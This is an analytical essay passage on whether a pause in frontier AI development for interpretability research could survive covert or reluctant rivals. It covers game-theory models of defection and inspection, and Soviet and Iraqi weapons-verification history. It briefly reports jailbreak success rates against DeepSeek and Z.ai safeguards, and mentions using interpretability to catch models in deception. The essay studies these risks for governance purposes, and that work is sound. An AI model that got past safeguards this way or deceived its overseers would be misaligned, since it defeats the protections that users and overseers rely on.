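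Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work, and rivals can use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did the same for an improved "lens", a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and their public demonstration runs on Qwen, a Chinese model. A secret project could download and use all of this without revealing itself, and the participants in the pause couldn't find out whether it had done so or check its results.

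The bigger obstacle is that Chinese developers may not make safety a priority. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

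Z.ai did take safety measures with GLM-5.3, a more recent model. It delayed the open release of the weights, citing safety. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Z.ai also said it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. So some safety practices did spread to a rival, in a weak form. These safeguards are meant to stop malicious users, so they are only indirect evidence of how hard Z.ai would look for unwanted goals in the model itself.

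Reluctant developers are more likely to adopt a method if it takes little time and computing power. A company trying to catch up might accept a check that adds two weeks to a project and skip one that adds six months. The correction to the Sonnet 4.5 audit is encouraging, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses it as an example of simple steering working better than complex methods. A natural language autoencoder requires training two more copies of the model, which would be harder for a covert project short of chips. Some developers may adopt interpretability for profit, since Amodei expects it to win business where customers need explanations, as in mortgage lending. But a developer who is sure that its model is harmless won't spend even a little time or computing power on safety, and one who is after profit will adopt the parts that customers notice.

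The participants can also use their own systems for defence. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. These repairs protect against both secret and unwilling rivals, because a repaired program is safer whoever attacks it. Interpretability gives defenders more reason to trust the system they use on their own code, although Glasswing went ahead without anything close to a complete understanding of the model. However, defenders can only repair weaknesses they know how to look for. A much more capable rival system might find others, or cause damage without attacking software at all.

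Finally, interpretability might let the participants end a pause safely. If they learn nothing, they will probably rush to resume when a rival catches up, with a model they understand no better than before. If they can show that their next system is safe, they can resume while they are still ahead, and perhaps use that system to protect others. But resuming requires evidence of safety, and according to Nanda, failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence of that. The participants might therefore keep finding clear reasons to stop without ever finding enough evidence to resume.

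A secret rival also makes it harder to decide how long to pause. Participants who believe they are twelve months ahead may plan a twelve-month pause, then discover that a covert project was only five months behind. To be safe, they would have to plan for the shortest lead they consider plausible, which could leave too little time for the interpretability research.

### Whether the plan speeds up the race

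Anthropic's plan depends on having a lead, and critics say that its efforts to stay ahead speed up the race. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about $500 billion in deals for computing capacity, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, and heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also complains that Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to drop its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

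Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and not selling to companies based in China, and said a good example has far more influence when a frontier company sets it. Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3, a few months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, might be an example of that influence, though Z.ai may have had its own reasons.

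The strategy is sound where it extends the lead by slowing the follower, but doubtful where it does so by speeding up the leader. Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and the follower, slowed by chip controls, in 36. If the leader stops just short of it, interpretability researchers have 36 months in all, 24 before the stop and 12 after. If the leader instead gets there in 18 months, the lead grows to 18 months, but the researchers still have 36 months in all, because their deadline is the date on which the follower arrives. Speeding up the leader doesn't postpone that date and may well bring it forward, since the follower then has better models to copy.

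So interpretability gets more time from holding the follower back, but not from the leader moving faster. Moving faster does let researchers study the more dangerous kind of model sooner, with better AI systems to help them, which may have some value. But it also means that such a model exists for longer, and that the plan depends for longer on the leader's willingness to stop.

China's response also matters. Anthropic argues that the prospects for safety talks are best when the United States is far ahead, and that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. The point about close races is convincing, but it is less clear that China would cooperate if it fell behind. It might instead put more money into its own chips, hide its best work, and treat any proposed pause as an attempt to keep it in second place.

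It is also uncertain whether anyone with a lead would use it to slow down. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei doubts that a slowdown is possible even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He thinks it might be just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that such evidence would most likely come from interpretability. On that view, interpretability needs a slowdown to mature, but the slowdown probably depends on evidence that interpretability research hasn't found yet. The research could still produce that evidence before it matures, since catching one model in a serious deception takes much less than a finished MRI.

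## Three formal models of why a developer would defect

Whether anyone would use a lead to slow down depends partly on what they could gain by carrying on. Game theorists study such choices by writing down what each player gets from every combination of decisions. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The payoffs in models of AI development are mostly invented, so the models can't establish how likely defection is, but they can show what it depends on and which of those factors interpretability might change.

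### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

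A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams choose without knowing anyone's capability, even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the benefit is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so:

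s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. For two teams, the risk falls to zero if either e drops to 0.5 or μ rises to 2. A higher μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less.

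More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about one another. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

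A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by taking risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner among many teams is then rarely a weak one. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

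The effect of information complicates the design of inspections, because inspectors who count chips also show each side where it stands relative to the other. This does no harm while the agreement holds, but if the agreement collapses, the parties may race more recklessly than if they had never signed it.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a partial pause, but their assumptions imply that if one of two teams pauses, the other becomes more careful. If one team drops out, the other has no rival and chooses total safety. If one team stays in the race but publicly commits to total safety, then with e = μ = 1 the other's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. The less careful team wins two times in three, and the overall risk is about 12%, compared with 50% without that commitment. In this model, all the danger comes from rivalry, because every team understands the risk it is running.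 Yudkowsky's second laboratory is dangerous because it doesn't understand the risk, so the result is reassuring only about outsiders who take the danger seriously.

Interpretability could reduce how much precautions slow a team down. Suppose a tool halves this slowdown, so that a team's score is its capability minus s/2. If both teams have the tool, both choose total safety and the 50% risk disappears. If only one has it, that team chooses total safety and the other stays at 1/2. Each wins half the time, so the risk is 25%. In this example, half the reduction in risk comes from giving the tool to the rival.

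### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is sure the other will hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race.

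*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that one set of assumptions can produce either game. In its model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

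Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%. In each cell below, country 1's payoff comes first.

Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1):

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Trust dilemma (c = 3):

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

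Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. First place is worth 8 more than second, so the higher chance is worth 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers the country's payoff by less than 2, and a trust dilemma if by more.

With the same numbers, a country should hold back if its confidence that the other will too is above 2/c. This threshold is 67% when c = 3 and 10% when c = 20. When c = 1, a country shouldn't hold back even if it is certain that the other will.

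Katzke and Futerman choose payoffs that make restraint rational with very little trust. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text.) Restraint is then the better choice for a state that sees more than a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, that its rival will also hold back, so verification can be far from perfect.

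Katzke and Futerman justify the wide gap by arguing that the power that would make winning the race decisive would also make it dangerous. Winning is decisive only if the winner's system could overpower the armed forces of other great powers, and a system that strong would be just as overwhelming if its developer lost control of it. Rivals might also attack to stop its completion, and the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. This is a good reply to someone who expects total military superiority, but a weaker one to someone who expects large ordinary benefits and little danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

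In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one, and would hold back only if it put China's chance below 10%.

Now suppose American interpretability researchers cut the first risk from 10% to 1%. The United States would then hold back only if it were more than 99% sure that China would too. In the payoff tables, this is like lowering c from 3 to 1. A race becomes less deadly, and each side gets 5 from it instead of 3, but the better outcome, in which each side gets 6, is no longer stable. Interpretability research that finds more danger than expected has the opposite effect. A pause meant for studying models might therefore end because the study seemed to go well,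 which would be a disaster if one side trusted its tools too much.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published in August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely catastrophe must be to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that a side that builds in secret and keeps control wins because its victim can't retaliate. Ash thought restraint made sense only if the chance of catastrophe was well above 50%, which would be right if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good.

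Just past the changeover, however, a trust dilemma is little better than a prisoner's dilemma. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's assumptions imply that a state that puts the risk at 11% should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be at least 44% sure. Ash's worry about secrecy therefore still matters a good deal to a state that considers the risk moderate.

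So far the two sides have been equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap between a leader and a follower, and finds that a partial pause can be an equilibrium. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a state which pauses can still win, though more slowly. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both choose the same policy. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty used, the paper's formulas imply that the leader should pause, even if the follower races, once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. The follower should keep racing until losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

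Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, and the follower wins about one time in three. The follower may agree exactly with the leader about the danger, but it would probably lose a safe contest, so it has less to lose by racing. Safer methods make it less willing to pause. If better tools cut the risk from racing from 15% to 5%, the follower stops only when losing control is about 6.1 times as bad as winning is good.

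### The inspection game

States can inspect one another, so trust between them doesn't have to rest on goodwill. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to break. Researchers began studying such games in the 1960s for disarmament.

Suppose a party that cheats and escapes gains G compared with complying. If inspectors catch it, it loses P compared with complying, and they catch it with probability p. It cheats if:

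(1 − p)G > pP

At the point of indifference, G − pG = pP, so G = p(G + P). The deterrence threshold is therefore:

p* = G/(G + P)

If G and P are both 10, inspectors must catch at least half of all cheats. Tripling the penalty to 30 lowers the threshold to 25%.

Gan solves a fuller version in which two countries pause and either may secretly advance. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country. Secretly advancing is worth 3.2 if it goes undetected, but 1.0 if the other country discovers it in time, because that country then restarts its own programme. So G is 0.7, P is 1.5, and the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

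This seemingly modest amount of monitoring is only enough to make cheating unattractive. A country that cheats anyway still escapes detection 68% of the time. Reducing that figure to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. The extra monitoring would protect the other side against a government that miscalculates or wants to win more than is assumed in the model.

Deterrence also becomes harder as the pause goes on. Chips accumulate, so a secret project that starts later reaches the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 a year later and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors have to work faster and at greater cost, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. If both countries do the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because such research makes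 complying more valuable and cheating less valuable. Interpretability research might contribute to this effect if both sides do it.

Those dates depend heavily on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in the same calculations, if the follower cheats while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader, yet the leader still reaches the final level of capability first.

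Deterrence also depends on the penalty. In Gan's game, the other country would rather restart than wait, so its threat to restart is believable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers detection but doesn't specify the response. If a cheat who is caught faces no penalty, P is zero and p* is 100%, so no realistic inspection deters anyone.

Adding more checks doesn't necessarily raise p. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a sensible cheat looks for the check it is most likely to get past, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If five checks each work 90% of the time and a sixth works 20% of the time, the overall chance is about 20%. Negotiators can also reduce G. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the key question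 for stability is which agreement least increases the first defector's chance of winning.

A developer that cheats also expects to gain less if it fears its own system. Suppose the developer gains 10 if its secret system works and loses 30 if the system goes wrong, and that P is 10. The table shows how the threshold depends on how risky the developer thinks the system is.

| Believed chance that the secret system goes wrong | Expected gain if undetected (G) | Deterrence threshold (p*) |
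|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50% |
| 2% | 9.2 | 48% |
| 10% | 6 | 38% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% |

In this table, an owner who believes the risk is 25% or more is deterred even without inspectors. Published interpretability research could raise a covert developer's estimate of the risk by exposing a danger common to all such systems, or lower it by supplying a method that seems to remove the danger. The research can't help inspectors find a model they don't suspect exists.

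### When any one of many developers can defect

With more developers, a small chance of defection by each becomes a large chance that somebody defects. If n developers decide independently and each defects with probability q, then:

chance that at least one defects = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 5%, the chance is 23% for five developers, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

A developer who defects needn't be selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers people who all want the common good but judge an action's value with some random error. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The paper gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and they kept it secret until the late 1970s. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they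 thought secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

In this model, if an action's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it have errors with a standard deviation of 1, each person wrongly thinks the action beneficial about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about half. Interpretability could help by making everyone's judgement more accurate. If it halved the errors, each person would be wrong 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the four acts would fall to about 9%.

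The formula overstates the danger if developers make the same mistakes, as they may well if they read the same research. If their errors are identical, the chance that at least one of four developers acts is no higher than the chance that a single developer would. But if they share a tool with a blind spot, they could all conclude at once that a dangerous system is safe.

A careful actor can correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, a person in a group of four should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 1, rather than above 0. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also objects to the idea that the curse afflicts all agents. But the correction requires humility, so a developer convinced that everyone else is too timid is unlikely to make it. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring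 to existing laws and institutions, which is easier to ask of a company than of a state outside a treaty.

The curse can also prevent a pause from starting, because one unduly pessimistic government can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

### Who makes the decision, and what they believe

All these calculations treat a state as one rational decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't, and note that an American government facing an election may favour short-term policies that harm the country later. In the inspection game, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating can depend heavily on who decides. Suppose cheating would gain a country 6 and discovery would cost it 14, so that a 30% chance of detection deters it. The director of a secret laboratory might also gain 6 but lose only 2 if discovered, because the director risks only a job and some reputation.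 Deterring the director would take a 75% chance. Katzke and Futerman's hope that a treaty would need little enforcement depends on such people not determining what their country does.

Beliefs about the danger may matter even more, because one sceptical country is enough to start a race that the other considers a terrible mistake. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose instead that country 1 thinks c is 3 and country 2 thinks it is 1. Country 2 sees a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates. Country 1 would much rather both held back, but once it expects country 2 to accelerate, it accelerates too, because that gives it 3 and holding back gives it 1.

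Evidence that convinces the sceptical developer, such as a test its own engineers can run, is therefore worth far more than further evidence for developers who are already worried. But a finding that worries only the careful developer could turn a race into a partial pause.

Repeating the game gives the countries a chance to punish defection, which usually makes cooperation easier. Repetition helps less as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn something from ordinary AI progress in each round before AGI arrives. The following thresholds use the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma above and assume that each country commits to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, mutual restraint is stable when holding back earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating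 alone. If the chance is 50%, holding back must earn at least 1 more per round.

Most of these models also end when somebody wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, everyone is safe if the winner is safe, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their own work doesn't cover the possibility that the loser keeps building. If a careless loser could still cause a catastrophe, winning would be worth less and mutual restraint would be more attractive.

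## Secret weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

In an inspection game, the modeller chooses the chance of detection. Past cases give some idea of how high it has been in practice. For years the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991. A decade later, American and British intelligence made the opposite mistake and reported Iraqi weapons that didn't exist.

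### The Soviet programme and the reasons for it

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention.

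The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites. Many belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in the late 1980s, about 32,000 of them under him (*Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, 1998). *Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999) gives a total of 70,000, also based on Alibek's account, while *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) puts Biopreparat alone at over 50,000. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making weapons if war approached.

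The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty even though the United States had already disarmed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls distrust of the American decision to disarm "an important factor". Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972, during their conversion to cancer research, and the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons.

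But Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false, and some people had other reasons to want the programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind. He reportedly said that the Party would not pay for medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Another reason Zilinskas lists for the decision is that the programme was likely to stay secret.

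Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision. The suspicion may therefore have been mainly a useful argument for people who wanted a Soviet programme anyway. Without inspections, however, it was hard for anyone in Moscow to refute them.

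The Soviet Union could have left the convention with three months' notice. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), no country has ever done so. Leaving openly warns a state's rivals, who may remain disarmed if it stays and cheats instead.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores drifted over the south of the city and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

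*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news got out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt carried the first brief report that October. As more details emerged, American analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. Arms controllers call satellites and signals intelligence national technical means, a state's own ways of watching others without their cooperation. These had recorded the clues, but analysts did not know what to look for until they heard rumours of the outbreak.

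The US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but some scientists had doubts. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and in 1989 he told the Senate that it supported the meat explanation. He was probably more sceptical because the same US agencies had earlier accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and the samples turned out to be bee droppings.

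Meselson was finally able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. They mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, and rarely did so again that month.

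Fifteen years after the leak, this proved that the anthrax had come from the military site, but not what the site was for. Meselson estimated that at most a gram had escaped, which could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds, and Alibek said the plant was producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

### What the defectors revealed

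Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect and nearly 18 years after the decision to expand the programme. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed the programme to be ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated.

Pasechnik's information did not end the programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. American and British inspectors visited some civilian sites in 1991, but Alibek said the Soviets covered up the evidence as best they could.

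Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in early 1992, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Alibek defected that year with further details. Russia then promised access to its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits failed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outside visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and under Vladimir Putin the Russian government has gone back to denying that the offensive programme existed.

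### The Iraqi programme that inspectors missed

Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how Iraq nearly made a bomb anyway. The inspections covered only the sites that a state had declared. The IAEA aims to detect at least 90% of diversions of the most sensitive material at such sites, but Iraq was using secret sites, which the inspectors had no good way to find. The scale of the Iraqi programme became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991.

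Governments then negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location. Many countries still haven't accepted one. The inspectors also depend on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look, and Baker considers these tips irreplaceable. The inspectors in turn make the agencies' claims more credible, since other governments are more likely to believe an international body than a rival's spies.

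According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that went undetected. In 1988, for example, no violations of the Biological Weapons Convention had been proven, although the Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons programme.

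### The Iraqi weapons that didn't exist

In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, both governments published their conclusions and pressed the United Nations to require more intrusive inspections. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and nobody found any stockpiles afterwards either.

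A presidential commission on weapons intelligence investigated the error, and its report (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly everything they said about Iraq's weapons before the war. It criticised how they had reached their judgments and how they had presented them to policymakers. An earlier Senate inquiry, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005), found that the agencies had overstated the evidence or gone beyond it. It said that "groupthink" had left CIA analysts incapable of considering that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons.

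Insiders can also mislead. One of the main sources was an informant known as Curveball, whom American intelligence officers did not interview until after the war.

The agencies' defenders asked how anyone could have concluded that Iraq had no such weapons, since it had used them before and had deceived and obstructed inspectors. That record was a fair reason for initial suspicion. But if analysts treat an empty building as a sign of good hiding, a country without weapons has no way to clear itself. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty when they find no deception in a model.

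### What carries over to AI

*Governing dual-use technologies* takes the Soviet case as evidence that AI agreements will need robust verification, such as inspections at short notice. But it also mentions that in 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because a cheat could still have hidden a large programme at undeclared sites. The Iraqi case before 1991 shows that this danger is real. Baker still recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI that governments can quickly strengthen, because each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. I think that's sensible, but only if people survive the first serious failure.

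Insiders were the best source in the Soviet case, but only a very large programme produced one. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average between the end of 1971 and Pasechnik's defection, it produced one such defector in about half a million person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 staff would produce one every 500 years. AI researchers might be far more likely to talk, because Soviet scientists couldn't easily leave the country and few knew about the whole programme. But even if AI researchers were a hundred times as likely to talk, the average wait would be five years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, which might shorten the wait. Scher also expects AI systems to be doing much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, in which case a covert project would need fewer staff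 and so have fewer potential defectors.

Insiders can also help a covert project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, and two spies supplied a plutonium bomb design. Chip controls could fail similarly if a spy passes on a method that needs fewer chips.

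False alarms make cheating harder to deter. In the inspection game, suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f, and that it then suffers the same penalty P as a cheat. Honesty now has an expected cost of fP, so the deterrence threshold rises:

p* = (G + fP)/(G + P)

If G and P are both 10, a 20% chance of a false accusation raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. False alarms can outnumber true ones when cheating is rare. If one state in twenty cheats, and intelligence agencies catch 80% of cheats but wrongly accuse 10% of honest states, about 30% of their accusations are correct. Participants who abandon an AI pause over a false alarm lose the time they wanted for interpretability and gain no protection. If they ignore an alarm that proves false, they may be slower to believe the next one, as some scientists were after "yellow rain".

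Suspicion could be a particular problem for a pause meant for interpretability research, because the participants would keep their most capable models, many of their researchers and enough chips to study the models. To a suspicious outsider this might look like a covert project, much as defensive biological research can look like weapons work. Cheats could also use this resemblance to hide their work. In the late 1980s, Alibek oversaw a plan to conceal research on smallpox weapons by doing most of the experiments on related viruses and calling the work vaccine research. An AI developer could similarly test forbidden training methods on small, permitted models and call the work safety research.

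The Soviet case also offers a little evidence about whether a covert project would adopt other people's safety methods. Leitenberg says that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the earlier American programme, and that careless American publications had helped. But the Soviets did not copy the American rule that a vaccine or treatment had to exist for any agent under study. According to Alibek, they thought the best agents were those with no prevention or cure. An AI developer has more reason to be careful, because it wants a system that obeys it. Still, the missing filter at Sverdlovsk suggests that even a precaution that protects a project's own staff and neighbours can fail through neglect.

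### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Training a frontier model should be harder to hide than making anthrax. Tucker notes that before 1991 Iraq produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in the kind of plant that makes protein for animal feed. Frontier training needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Baker's optimism applies only to large-scale training like this, and it assumes that governments first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' secrets. Baker adds that states outside an agreement would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or blocked in some other way.

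Scher is more pessimistic, but is discussing AI research specifically. Chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research that leave much of a physical trace, and many experiments need few of them. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to find about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need bigger and more visible tests.

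A finished model is much harder to control than a finished weapon. Inspectors can count missiles and watch a government destroy its anthrax, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. A government that admits to a covert AI project could hand over its chips and still be unable to prove it had deleted every copy.

Inspectors would also have less time to find a secret AI programme. The Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a major war, so Pasechnik's information was still valuable after 14 years. In Gan's model, a follower needs only twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. An unaligned system might also do harm without anyone deciding to use it. If inspectors took even a tenth as long as Western intelligence took to learn the scale of the Soviet programme, they would probably be too late.

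Baker and Scher disagree less than they seem to, since Baker writes mainly about large training runs and Scher about research. Which is the better guide depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. As long as such a system needs a huge data centre, AI resembles nuclear weapons, whose materials are scarce and whose factories are hard to hide. As algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips required, AI becomes more like biological weapons, which may need only a small, ordinary-looking building.

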